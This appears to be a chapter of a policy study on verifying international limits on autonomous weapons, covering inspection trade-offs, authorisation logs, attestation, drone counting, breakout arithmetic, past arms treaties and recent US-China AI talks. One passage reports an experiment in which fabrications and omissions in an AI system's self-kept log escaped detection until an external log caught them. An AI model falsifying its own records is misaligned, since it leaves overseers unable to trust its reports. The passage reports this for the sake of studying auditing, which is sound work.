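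Nuclear inspectors have instruments that can detect violations, but no comparable instrument exists for a drone's targeting program. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched uranium, which separates civilian fuel from bomb material, whereas permitted and prohibited computing leave no such physical traces in a data centre. Fujimoto and Benz describe how, under the Cold War missile treaties, a neutron detector could tell a banned Soviet SS-20 missile from a permitted SS-25 that looked the same from outside.

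### How much may an inspector learn?

Inspectors could learn more by reading the code. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why an army would refuse to let them. Inspection has to reveal enough to make cheating unattractive. But if it reveals too much about the army's weaknesses, the inspecting state may do better by exploiting them than by keeping the agreement. A deal that depends on inspections is possible only if some level of openness deters cheating without making the army too vulnerable.

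In a simplified version of their model, suppose each state gains 10 points from an agreement. A state that cheats gains 30 if it gets away with it and nothing if inspectors catch it. If they catch it with probability q, cheating is worth 30(1 − q) on average, so the state complies when q is at least 2/3. But inspections also reveal information that would help the inspecting state attack. Suppose this makes an attack worth 12q. The inspecting state prefers the agreement as long as 12q is no more than 10, so q can be at most 5/6. Any inspection system that catches between 67 and 83 percent of cheating will therefore work. If inspections reveal more sensitive information and an attack is worth 20q, q can be at most 1/2. That is below the 2/3 needed to deter cheating, so no system will work.

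Coe and Vaynman give the example of Iraq, whose government had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that guarded him. The United States was backing attempts to overthrow him at the time and could have used what the inspectors saw. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

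Targeting code is at least as sensitive as a palace floor plan. An enemy engineer could test thousands of paint patterns and decoys on a copy to find which ones fool it. If the code contained a library of radar signatures like the Harpy's, the engineer could see which radars were missing and switch those on without fear of being targeted. The army that shared the code would be vulnerable for as long as it used it, but the shared copy would prove compliance only until the next update. Turkey's objection in Geneva to sharing source code is therefore unsurprising.

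Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could inspect each state and report only whether it was complying. Both rivals would have to believe that the third party was neutral and that neither of them could bribe or hack it. Coe and Vaynman also point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a small violation changes the balance less. For the same reason, inspectors could tolerate more uncertainty under a high cap on drones than under a complete ban.

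Most proposals for verifying limits on autonomous weapons are meant to work without inspectors reading the weapons' code. A few use methods that governments already apply to other weapons, but others exist only as designs.

| Method | What it might reveal | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed records of human authorisation | An attack that no person ordered | No, although the basic software is in common use |
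| Remote checks of a drone's software | A program that differs from the approved one | To protect devices from hackers, not between rival armies |
| Observed exercises and tests | Weapons operating without pilots | Yes, for conventional forces in Europe |
| Counts of launchers and factory output | A build-up of large weapons | Yes, for missiles, but not for small drones |
| Tracking of components | Unusual purchases of chips, motors or magnets | Partly, through export controls |
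| Monitoring of computing power | Large-scale AI training | Power monitoring is usable now, but meters on the chips are still in development |

### Records of who gave the order

Gubrud and Altmann gave up on proving that a weapon cannot attack by itself. They proposed proving afterwards that a person had ordered each attack. Their system would work as follows:

1. The operator's console records the video that the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander.
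2. A device called a glass box, whose design is open to everyone, computes a hash of this record. A hash is a short code that comes out differently if anyone changes even one bit of the original. The box stores it with the time of the command.
3. The console sends the code to a second glass box on the weapon, which also notes when the weapon fired.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collect the codes, which reveal nothing about the attack. The army keeps the records.
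5. If the inspectors later ask about an attack, the army hands over its record and they compute the hash again. A match shows that nobody has altered the record, and the two times show whether the command came before the shot.

Altmann would let armies wait months, though probably not much more than a year, before handing over the record of an attack, so that the record would no longer help the enemy. Inspectors could pick attacks at random or ask about suspicious ones. He argues that the cost would be negligible, since armies already record their remotely controlled attacks.

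The system would make it hard to invent a human order after an attack, but an army could leave an attack out of the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), which deals with civilian software, explains that sealing a log can show that nobody has changed the entries, but not that the log is complete. It cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an AI system's own software kept. Sealing that log exposed none, while a separate log kept outside the software exposed all 28. The glass box on the weapon provides some of this independence, because it can detect a shot even if the console recorded nothing, but it does not help with a drone that the army never registered.

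A genuine record may also fail to show how little the person did. An operator who approved 400 targets an hour, all chosen by software, would produce 400 valid records. The recorded times would at least show that each decision took nine seconds on average. Gubrud and Altmann want commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on the machine's assessment, but a video of hands on a console cannot show whether anyone made that judgement.

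Jamming is a more practical problem. If the enemy cuts the radio link just after a pilot has chosen a truck, the code may never reach the drone, and the pilot's attack would then look autonomous. Many attack drones also destroy themselves, along with any box on board. Altmann suggests that these drones send their data to the console before impact, but that would also need a working link. Inspectors would have to either accept jamming as an excuse, which would make cheating easy, or reject it and accuse honest armies.

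The main weakness is that the records concern attacks, and an army makes none in peacetime. It could stockpile autonomous drones for years and first break the rule on the opening day of a war. Gubrud and Altmann thought that their records, combined with inspections and investigations of suspicious incidents, would be enough for weapons aimed at people and lesser military targets, but they wanted stronger measures for weapons that could change the strategic balance. The system is therefore better suited to a rule meant to protect civilians and soldiers than to a limit meant to reassure planners in Washington and Beijing.

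### Checking a program without reading it

Engineers can already check which program a distant device is running, using a method called remote attestation. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes how it works for drones. The checker sends a challenge, and the drone computes a reply that should be correct only if its software matches an approved version. Inspectors could repeat the check often, which would reduce the risk of a state updating the software the day after an inspection.

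But somebody would first have to examine the approved version, which brings back the dispute over source code. The drone's owner could also cheat. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) lists ways to defeat such checks, including resending an old valid reply and bypassing the safeguards that stop a device from starting with unapproved software. Engineers designed attestation mainly to protect owners from hackers, but in arms control the owner is the suspect, and can take the drone apart at leisure or add a second computer hidden from the inspectors.

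Special chips could go further and block forbidden programs from running. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers putting them in military drones, but calls the idea quite speculative. It is unclear whether arms control commitments can be translated into rules that a chip could check. A rule against firing without a signed command might be simple enough, but a requirement for adequate human judgement is not. Generals would also worry that an enemy might learn to use the chips to block their weapons.

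### Watching tests and battles

Gubrud and Altmann argue that an army could not rely on a powerful autonomous force without testing it extensively under full autonomous control, and that such extensive tests would be hard to hide. Foreign officers already observe large exercises under a European agreement, the Vienna Document, and Altmann proposes extending these visits to cover uncrewed weapons.

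Observers could ask an army to cut a drone's radio link and see whether the drone still attacks. An attack would show that it is an autonomous weapon, but if it turns back, the observers learn only how it behaves with the software installed for the demonstration. An army could also make development harder to observe by doing much of it in simulators, or by testing the weapons in small numbers in other countries' wars.

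Armies may find it harder to hide autonomy in battle. Lawfare suggests that sensors might pick up reactions too fast for any human, and that hundreds of drones attacking together probably do not each have a pilot. Altmann adds that a swarm splitting into many independent groups might need more operators than an army could plausibly have. An army could program a delay into its weapons to avoid suspicion, but would lose some of the speed that made autonomy attractive.

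Numbers alone can mislead, however. A hundred drones flying to a hundred fixed map positions need no pilots, but they are not autonomous weapons if people chose every position. Wreckage is better evidence, as the drones recovered in Zaporizhzhia showed, but it usually becomes available only after somebody has used the weapon.

### Counting drones, factories and parts

A limit could cap the number of armed drones, whatever their software. Remotely piloted drones would have to count too, because an army could otherwise build 50,000 of them legally and make them autonomous overnight.

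Satellites and inspectors could probably count the largest craft, such as China's 16-tonne Jiu Tian or its large uncrewed submarines. Small drones would be harder to count. If a folded drone fits in a box of 50 by 50 by 20 centimetres, a standard shipping container holds about 500 of them with some room to spare, and 20 containers hold 10,000. Counting launchers would not help with quadcopters, which can take off from a car park. It would help with drones that need a launcher, since launching 10,000 of them at once from trucks with 48 tubes each would take about 208 trucks.

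Inspectors could also watch the factories. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann propose routine visits to sites where armies and companies develop, test, make and store remotely operated weapons, while each country's intelligence services look for any large secret programme. Sensors at a factory gate could count the weapons leaving without revealing how they work. Americans designed a sensor to do this at a Soviet missile plant in the 1980s. This might work at a large weapons factory, but it would miss Ukrainian-style workshops in people's kitchens and a civilian drone plant that switched to making weapons.

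The remaining option is to monitor the parts. As Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain in *Dual Use Deception*, states may want to limit a military technology without limiting its valuable civilian uses. This would be hard to do with motors. If civilian industry used 20 million small motors a year and inspectors could account for them to within 1 percent, an army could divert 200,000 without anyone noticing, enough for 50,000 quadcopters with four motors each.

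Warheads look more promising to monitor because delivery companies do not need them, but a country with a large artillery industry could hide the explosive that goes into them. Ten thousand warheads with two kilograms of explosive each contain 20 tonnes, about as much as 2,000 heavy artillery shells. The Mesquite plant in Texas alone was meant to make 30,000 shell bodies a month.

Chips are easier to trace in principle, since a few companies make the advanced ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reviews ways to track and inspect AI chips for agreements that set a threshold of computing power. It covers specialised AI accelerators but not consumer graphics chips or ordinary processors, and it considers whether the methods are technically feasible, not whether governments would accept them. A threshold high enough to exempt ordinary businesses would also exempt the small computer in an attack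 drone. Small computers of this kind, including Nvidia modules, keep turning up in Russian weapons despite export controls.

### Monitoring computing power

Researchers have done much more work on verifying limits on advanced AI than on verifying limits on autonomous weapons, and the two problems have limited overlap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) deals with the most capable general-purpose systems and does not cover autonomous weapons. Training such a system takes a huge data centre, which uses a lot of electricity and is hard to hide. Training software to recognise a tank takes far less computing power, so a university laboratory or a small company can do it.

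The methods that a treaty would need most are also unfinished. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by how soon governments could use them. Power monitoring, physical inspections, and analysis of trade data are available now. Meters built into chips, proofs of what a developer has trained, and switches that could turn the hardware off are still in research and development.

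*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers one of the more concrete designs. Devices attached to the cables of a declared data centre would capture the traffic entering and leaving it, so that inspectors could later check the owner's claims about what was computed there. Neither side would need to trust the other's processors. The design is still schematic and does not address how to find undeclared computers.

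Monitoring data centres might help verify agreements about the large AI systems that plan operations or run factories. But it would reveal almost nothing about how many drones a rival has or whether they can attack without a pilot.

### How much could a rival build before anyone noticed?

A limit does not need perfect verification if the other side can discover cheating and respond before it matters. The danger is breakout, which depends on how fast the cheat can build. A stock that doubles every T months grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t months.

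Suppose an agreement caps each side at 10,000 drones and inspectors take six months to detect a violation. A side that secretly doubles its stock every year would have about 14,000 drones by then, while one that doubles it every three months would have 40,000. To catch the faster build-up at 14,000, inspectors would have to detect it within six weeks.

If the other side then spends three months arguing over the evidence and restarting its own production, the slower cheat reaches about 17,000 and the faster one 80,000. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), in a paper sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to confront violations because it wants to protect the agreement, and keeps complying long after its opponents have stopped. If that is right, faster inspections would solve only part of the problem.

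Doubling every three months is fast but not absurd. If Dasdan's doubtful figures for Ukraine are read as a rise from 50 drones a month to 5,000 in two years, output would have doubled about every three and a half months, though both armies were at war and started from a low base. No factory can keep up such growth for long, because it runs out of batteries, explosives or places to store the drones, but a cheat needs only a few doublings.

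Automation could make breakout both faster and harder to detect. A plant that relies on hand assembly has to hire more people, who need training and housing and may talk. An automated plant with spare capacity could run through the night with almost the same staff. Inspectors would have to look for extra electricity use, deliveries and outgoing trucks, and if the plant normally makes civilian goods, these signs would reveal little. But large automated plants are expensive and stay in one place, so permanent sensors are easier to install there than at thousands of workshops.

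Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections revealed no other military secrets, a deal would be possible however quickly a state could arm. With perfect monitoring, its rival would learn of the build-up at once and could respond as fast as it would have without an agreement. This assumes that the rival has kept its ability to respond. A country that had closed its drone factories because it trusted the agreement would be worse off, if the other side armed, than if it had never signed.

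An army could break out of a limit without producing more drones, by using software to make its piloted drones autonomous. The conversion takes no new parts and leaves nothing that satellites could detect, so faster factory inspections would not help. Counting piloted drones from the start would limit how many the army could convert, but not how quickly.

### An agreement with a clock

The time available to respond to a violation can also shrink while everyone is complying. In Gan's model of a pause in advanced AI development, the leading country starts six months ahead of its rival. Both stop improving their AI but keep adding computers. If the rival starts cheating on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen technology. If it starts after a year of compliance, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. Detecting a violation within ten months would therefore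 be soon enough at the start of the pause but too late a year later.

In Gan's example, an agreement that both countries would enter voluntarily stops being possible after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months. The figures are hypothetical, but the same mechanism could apply to weapons. A cap on drones would leave civilian industry free to install robots, and every new automated production line would shorten the time a state needed to break out of the agreement. Inspections that were frequent enough in the first year might have to become more frequent every year after.

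Gan also shows that deterring a cheat takes less monitoring than stopping one. In his example, a country gets 2.5 points if both sides comply, 3.2 if it cheats undetected, and 1 if its rival catches it in time. If the probability of detection is p, cheating is worth an average of 3.2(1 − p) + p points, which equals 2.5 when p is about 32 percent. Just above that level, a country that weighs the odds this way will comply even though it would probably get away with cheating.

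A 32 percent chance of detection will not reassure a general whose country might lose a war. Raising that chance to 90 percent would take about six times as much monitoring, more than either country in the example would pay for. The most monitoring they would accept catches a cheat less than half the time. Gan counts only the money that monitoring costs. If inspections also reveal military secrets, as Coe and Vaynman argue, the countries would accept even less monitoring.

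### Can a limit hold with little checking?

Some limits have held without inspectors. Gubrud and Altmann say that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, and on blinding lasers, although these agreements have no compliance measures. *AI and Arms Control* also considers the ban on blinding lasers a remarkable success so far. It adds that attempts to restrain submarine warfare and the bombing of cities failed, and that governments have a better chance of limiting particular uses of AI than of banning all military AI.

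These successes show that verification is not always necessary, but rivals may still need it for a weapon they badly want. An army would gain little from secretly keeping blinding lasers, but it might win a battle with 40,000 autonomous drones it had kept secretly. The ban on biological weapons had no formal verification either, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it.

A right to inspect may go unused. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the treaty banning chemical weapons allows members to demand an inspection of a suspected site, but nobody has ever carried one out. Governments also agree to inspections less often than they used to. AMC Insights (2026), published at Uppsala University, counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired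 in February 2026 without a successor. Its inspectors checked missiles and bombers, which are far easier to count than drones.

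## When have rivals limited weapons they found useful?

Several times in the past century, rivals have limited weapons they valued, but the limits on the most useful weapons seldom lasted longer than a generation. The record includes a naval treaty that held for 14 years, rules on submarines that collapsed in both world wars, and a ban on blinding lasers that has held since 1995.

### Battleships and submarines

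In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were competing to build battleships, and none wanted to pay for it. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, offered to scrap 846,000 tons of American ships if Britain scrapped 583,000 tons and Japan 449,000, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012). The treaty that followed in February 1922 came close to his plan. It capped the American and British battleship fleets at 525,000 tons each, Japan's at 315,000, and France's and Italy's at 175,000 each, according to the text printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). It also stopped nearly all new battleship construction for ten years.

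Japan accepted three-fifths of the American total because Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, saw that a cap would also shrink an American fleet that threatened Japanese interests in the Pacific, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The United States also promised to build no new bases in the Philippines or Guam, so its fleet would have had to fight far from home.

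*Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study of interwar treaties, reports that the negotiators do not seem even to have considered inspectors. Governments told each other the dimensions of new ships and relied on their naval attachés to notice anything else. The study concludes that all the signatories kept their word. This is a little generous, since Japan's Mogami-class cruisers, which fell under a follow-up treaty of 1930, came out well above their declared 8,500 tons. Attachés could miss the excess because they could count ships but had no way to weigh them. American officers also suspected for years that Japan was secretly fortifying its Pacific islands, which few foreigners could visit. That suspicion, which Japanese records later did not support, helped convince Americans that Japan would not honour any treaty.

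By the 1930s Japan's leaders wanted an empire more than they wanted to save money. In December 1934 they gave notice that Japan would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and its limits lapsed two years later. President Roosevelt could not credibly threaten to outbuild Japan, because the American public liked disarmament so much that the navy had not even built up to its treaty limit.

The treaty also pushed navies towards a newer weapon, the aircraft carrier, by letting each of them convert two unfinished hulls. Two of the six Japanese carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor, the Akagi and the Kaga, had begun as a battlecruiser and a battleship that Japan could not complete under the limits. A cap on one kind of drone might likewise lead states to spend more on weapons the cap left out.

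Attempts to restrain submarines were much less successful. Maritime law had long required a warship to warn a merchant ship and see its crew to safety before sinking it, and governments applied this rule to submarines in 1930 and again in 1936. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that submarine captains could hardly comply because a submarine survives by hiding, is easy to ram or shell on the surface, and has no room for captured sailors.

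Germany mostly followed the rule in the first months of the First World War. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to treat any approaching submarine as hostile, and by 1917 Germany was sinking ships without warning. Much the same sequence began within weeks of the outbreak of war in 1939. The United States dropped the rule hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and the judges at Nuremberg later did not base Admiral Dönitz's sentence on his breaches of it, partly because American submarines had done the same thing.

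A rule that a person must approve every attack would put an army in a similar position whenever the enemy jammed its drones. To comply, the army would have to hold the drones back just when their autonomy was most useful.

### Germs and missiles

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling germ weapons, which were worth less to the superpowers than to almost anyone else. The United States and the Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons, and germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the army that releases them. President Nixon's advisers also saw little sense in perfecting a cheap weapon of mass destruction that poorer countries could copy.

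The convention does not provide for inspections. A government that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia and China each have a veto. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats. Scharre and Lamberth rate the ban "generally successful, with some exceptions", which is too mild given that the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme while the treaty was in force. Still, no government now openly claims a right to own biological weapons.

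In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. These missiles could hit command posts in Europe within minutes, which made them valuable but made a crisis more dangerous. Both sides could still reach most of the same targets from submarines, aircraft or longer-range launchers. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors from the other side watched.

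The negotiators banned the missiles whatever warhead they carried, because a missile's range is easier to observe than its warhead. Scharre and Lamberth suggest doing the same with drones. If governments fear swarms of small drones that target people, they could ban all small armed drones instead of only the autonomous ones. That limit would be easier to check, but armies would have to give up far more, because they now depend on small armed drones piloted by people.

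The inspections under the missile treaty ended in 2001. Later that decade, according to American intelligence, Russia began testing a banned cruise missile. Dan Coats, then the director of national intelligence, said in 2018 that Russia had flown the missile a long distance from a fixed launcher and a short distance from a mobile one. The treaty allowed each kind of test under certain conditions, but together the tests helped Russia develop a missile that the treaty banned. The United States withdrew in 2019, both because of this missile and because the treaty did not bind China. An American admiral had told Congress in 2017 that about 95 percent of China's land-based missiles would have violated the treaty if China had been a party to it.

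### Lasers and landmines

In the early 1990s the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser that could damage eyes, and a Chinese company was advertising a blinding laser at arms fairs. In 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) banned lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies could still dazzle enemy soldiers temporarily or shoot them. The ban has no provision for inspections, but no army is known to have fielded such a laser, and the United States, China and Russia have all joined.

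Landmines were already in wide use when governments tried to limit them. A 1980 CCW protocol required armies to keep mines away from civilians or mark the minefields, and many armies ignored it. By the mid-1990s more than 110 million mines lay in 68 countries. In 1997, 122 states signed a treaty outside the CCW that banned the use, production and stockpiling of antipersonnel mines, which a person's weight or presence sets off. Members must report on the destruction of their stocks. They have removed or destroyed more than 53 million mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined.

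An army can use mines to slow infantry along a border it has too few soldiers to guard. This mattered less to Russia's neighbours in the 1990s than it did after Russia invaded Ukraine and laid antipersonnel mines there. Five countries that border Russia have since left the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. Ukraine has also announced that it wants to leave, but under the treaty a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is at war. The treaty still has 162 members, and Lebanon joined in May 2026, but it has lost several of the members with the strongest military reasons to want mines.

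### What helped a limit hold

Scharre and Lamberth compared a much longer list of limits, going back to ancient Hindu rules against poisoned and barbed arrows. They conclude that governments want a limit when a weapon seems more horrible than useful. The limit is more likely to hold if it is clear, needs only a few states to cooperate and lets each state see whether the others are complying. In wartime, fear of retaliation in kind restrains states more than law does, and they found that a treaty's legal status made little or no difference.

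A weapon's usefulness matters most to whether rivals limit it, which fits the contrast between submarines and blinding lasers. But usefulness doesn't explain every case. Poison gas is useful even as a threat, because soldiers who expect it have to fight in masks. Yet Britain and Germany kept stocks of gas throughout the Second World War without using it against each other.

They also began that war by trying not to bomb each other's cities. But their rule allowed attacks on factories and railways, many of which stood in cities, and bombers were too inaccurate to hit only those targets. On 24 August 1940 German bombers lost their way at night and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and soon both air forces were attacking cities on purpose. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that "no gas" worked because it was simple, whereas "some gas" would have raised endless questions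 about how much and where. The bombing also shows that one navigational error can end restraint that rests on fear of retaliation, and a misfiring drone could do the same.

The evidence on whether inspections improve compliance is mixed. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study found no meaningful relationship between supervision and compliance. Germany broke the heavily inspected Treaty of Versailles far more often than the naval powers broke treaties that had no inspectors. However, the victors had imposed Versailles on Germany, and governments tend to send inspectors where they already expect cheating. For nuclear weapons, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) found that the strongest widely used inspection systems had no known major failures, while weaker predecessors had significant ones. Compliance seems to depend on whether a rival can detect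 violations, which for battleships took little more than visual observation by an attaché.

Six cases are a weak basis for a theory with six conditions. Even if each condition were either present or absent, there would be 64 possible combinations, most of them with no case. Hindsight also distorts the scoring, because a weapon comes to look useless after armies have done without it for thirty years. A ban counts as a success if cheating goes undetected, so an analyst in 1978 could have listed the ban on biological weapons as a success. According to the 1968 study, the treaties between the world wars offer "historical precedent for nearly any sophisticated argument".

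### A treaty that met the conditions and still ended

New START does not fit this theory well. It expired in February 2026 even though it had two parties, a clear cap of 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, and detailed inspections, and either side could have responded to a build-up by the other with its own.

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, a year into the war in Ukraine, though he said Russia would keep to the numerical limits. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did too, but they signed nothing before the treaty lapsed.

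China's growing arsenal makes a successor treaty harder to design. Two rivals can agree on equality, but the ratios that three rivals want may be incompatible. If Washington wants as many warheads as Moscow and Beijing combined, and Moscow insists on as many as Washington, both demands can be met only if Beijing has none.

The United States and Russia had already left other agreements. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 because it was worried about North Korea and Iran. It left the Open Skies agreement on observation flights in 2020, and Russia followed a year later. Russia suspended its part in the treaty on conventional forces in Europe in 2007 and withdrew completely in 2023. Over those years, relations between the governments had worsened and they had new rivals to consider, though missiles and tanks were no harder to count. A limit on autonomous weapons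 could therefore meet every condition and still fail for political reasons.

Scharre and Lamberth observe that successful agreements tend to build on earlier ones. The end of a treaty probably makes later agreements harder to reach, because each side loses inspectors and officials who knew how to deal with the other.

### How autonomous weapons score

The scores below are judgements, and they differ greatly among a ban on all autonomous weapons, a ban on those that attack people, and a rule that a person must decide every nuclear launch.

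| Condition | Total ban | Ban on attacking people | Human decision on nuclear launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low military value | Poor | Poor to mixed | Good |
| High horror | Mixed | Good | Good |
| Clear line | Poor | Mixed | Mixed |
| Few parties needed | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Checkable compliance | Poor | Poor before a war, mixed afterwards | Poor |
| Fear of retaliation in kind | Mixed | Mixed | Hardly needed |

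A total ban on autonomous weapons does badly on almost every criterion. It would take away both missile defences and drones that keep working under jamming, and few people are horrified by a machine that shoots down a missile. Governments have spent years arguing over what an autonomous weapon is. Dozens of countries and many armed groups could build one, and rivals cannot see each other's software. Fear of retaliation might restrain some uses, but an army that expects to lose its radio links on the first day of a war will probably use autonomous weapons without waiting to see what the enemy does.

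Banning autonomous attacks on people would let navies keep most of the weapons they want for fighting other navies. An army trying to stop infantry would give up much more, so the ban scores no better than mixed on military value. Public opinion favors the ban, since fully autonomous killing is consistently unpopular in surveys. The ban would clearly protect a soldier on foot, but it is less clear whether it would protect a truck with six soldiers inside. Compliance would be easier to check after an attack than before one, since investigators can sometimes recover a drone and examine its code, as they did in Zaporizhzhia. The threat of retaliation would deter an army whose own soldiers are exposed to the same drones, but it would do little to deter an armed group that doesn't mind losing fighters or a great power attacking a country that has no such drones.

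The rule that a person must stay in charge of nuclear weapons scores best because leaders have little to gain from letting a machine start a nuclear war. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and three of them could adopt the rule without the rest. The line between human and machine decisions is not always clear, because a president might formally decide after software has chosen the options and estimated the odds. Scharre and Lamberth point out that an adversary probably could not observe how a state uses AI in its nuclear command. That would seriously weaken a limit on most other weapons, but a state has its own reasons to keep a person in charge of its nuclear weapons even if its rival does not, so this rule can survive with less checking. The exception is a government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike and sees automatic retaliation as insurance.

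### Are autonomous weapons like blinding lasers?

Campaigners often cite the laser ban as proof that governments can prohibit a weapon before it spreads. The ban gives their claim some support, because blinding an enemy gunner would have been useful, at least two countries had the technology, and governments reached the ban by consensus in the CCW.

Armies had good substitutes for blinding lasers when a treaty banned them in the 1990s, but they have no equally good substitute for a drone that can find its target without a radio link. The ban also came before any army relied on blinding lasers, whereas ships have carried automatic guns for decades and Russia has already used drones that select targets. It is also uncertain whether the treaty made the difference, because armies might have lost interest in blinding lasers anyway.

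The laser ban covers lasers "specifically designed" to blind, so it depends on the designer's purpose. Scharre and Lamberth think such rules suit new technologies, because negotiators cannot predict technical details. The expert group in Geneva instead defined autonomous weapons by what they can do. Generals would accept a rule about purpose more easily, because they could keep a drone with several uses, but a rival would find it even harder to prove a violation.

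Antipersonnel mines are a closer match for autonomous weapons that attack people. A mine also strikes when a sensor detects a person, without anyone choosing the victim. The 1997 treaty distinguishes mines set off by people from mines set off by vehicles, and a ban on autonomous weapons that attack people would need roughly the same distinction. The treaty's supporters secured it by leaving the consensus process, but the three great powers never signed.

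## What could rivals agree on while they distrust each other?

Rivals can often accept measures that leave their arsenals intact. Hotlines, advance notice of tests and rules for boats that meet at night require far less trust than a cap on drones, because a government whose rival cheats still has all its weapons. Moscow and Washington agreed on several such measures during the Cold War. Washington and Beijing have begun to do the same since 2024, though some of their promises are so vague that it is hard to say what would break them.

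### What the leaders have promised

| Date | Where the promise appears | Subject | What it asks of governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Written accounts by the United States and China | Decisions to use nuclear weapons | Keep a human in control |
| September 2026 | Written accounts by the United States and China | Risks and incidents involving AI | Talk by November and set up a channel |
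| November 2026 | An interview with the US treasury secretary | "Major military actions" | Keep a human involved |
| November 2026 | A joint declaration with Russia | Nuclear risks | Hold a dialogue, with no date |

At their 2024 meeting in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This covers the decision itself, but not the satellites and radars that would report an attack or software that ranks a president's options in the minutes before he decides. In 2022 the United States had gone further on its own, declaring that humans would stay in the loop for actions critical to informing a president's decision as well as carrying it out. The 2024 promise therefore probably did not change American practice, and neither government offered to show the other how it keeps the promise.

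The September 2026 arrangement grew out of trade talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. After Xi's visit to the White House, Washington announced a channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses the Trump administration's name for AI. According to War on the Rocks, neither has enforcement or verification, so they are confidence-building measures, not arms control.

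They are also mostly about civilian AI. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent listed runaway AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to armed groups as possible subjects. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Both governments would first need to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. A warning about an armed boat drifting towards a foreign frigate would need a faster route, from one naval headquarters to another.

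The November understanding comes closest to addressing autonomous weapons, but its terms are the least clear. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent describes it both as a principle that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes and as a principle that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The first, broader version could rule out a drone that chooses which truck to attack. The second hardly rules out anything, because a general's order to launch a thousand such drones would count as human involvement in a major military action.

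China has not confirmed either version. Its state news agency, Xinhua, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The quoted line is a proposal and does not mention military decisions. VOA did not find the understanding in any written statement from the talks. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought some minimal limits on AI were good but had not discussed definitions, according to 張's *特朗普：APEC之行意義重大 周五將白宮召開記者會* (2026). By the end of the month, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

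The dialogue promised for November has not produced a public result either. In a speech that month, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that on the day of the summit they still had to settle the details of the incident channel.

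### Russia's place

Russia is not part of the American-Chinese talks on AI, but it joined the United States and China in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 for the first summit of the three presidents. The four points of the summit's declaration, which appears in Sputnik's *Trump, Putin, Xi Discussed International Situation, Strategic Stability* (2026), cover United Nations reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of officials from international courts, and nuclear war, but not AI. The three governments promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

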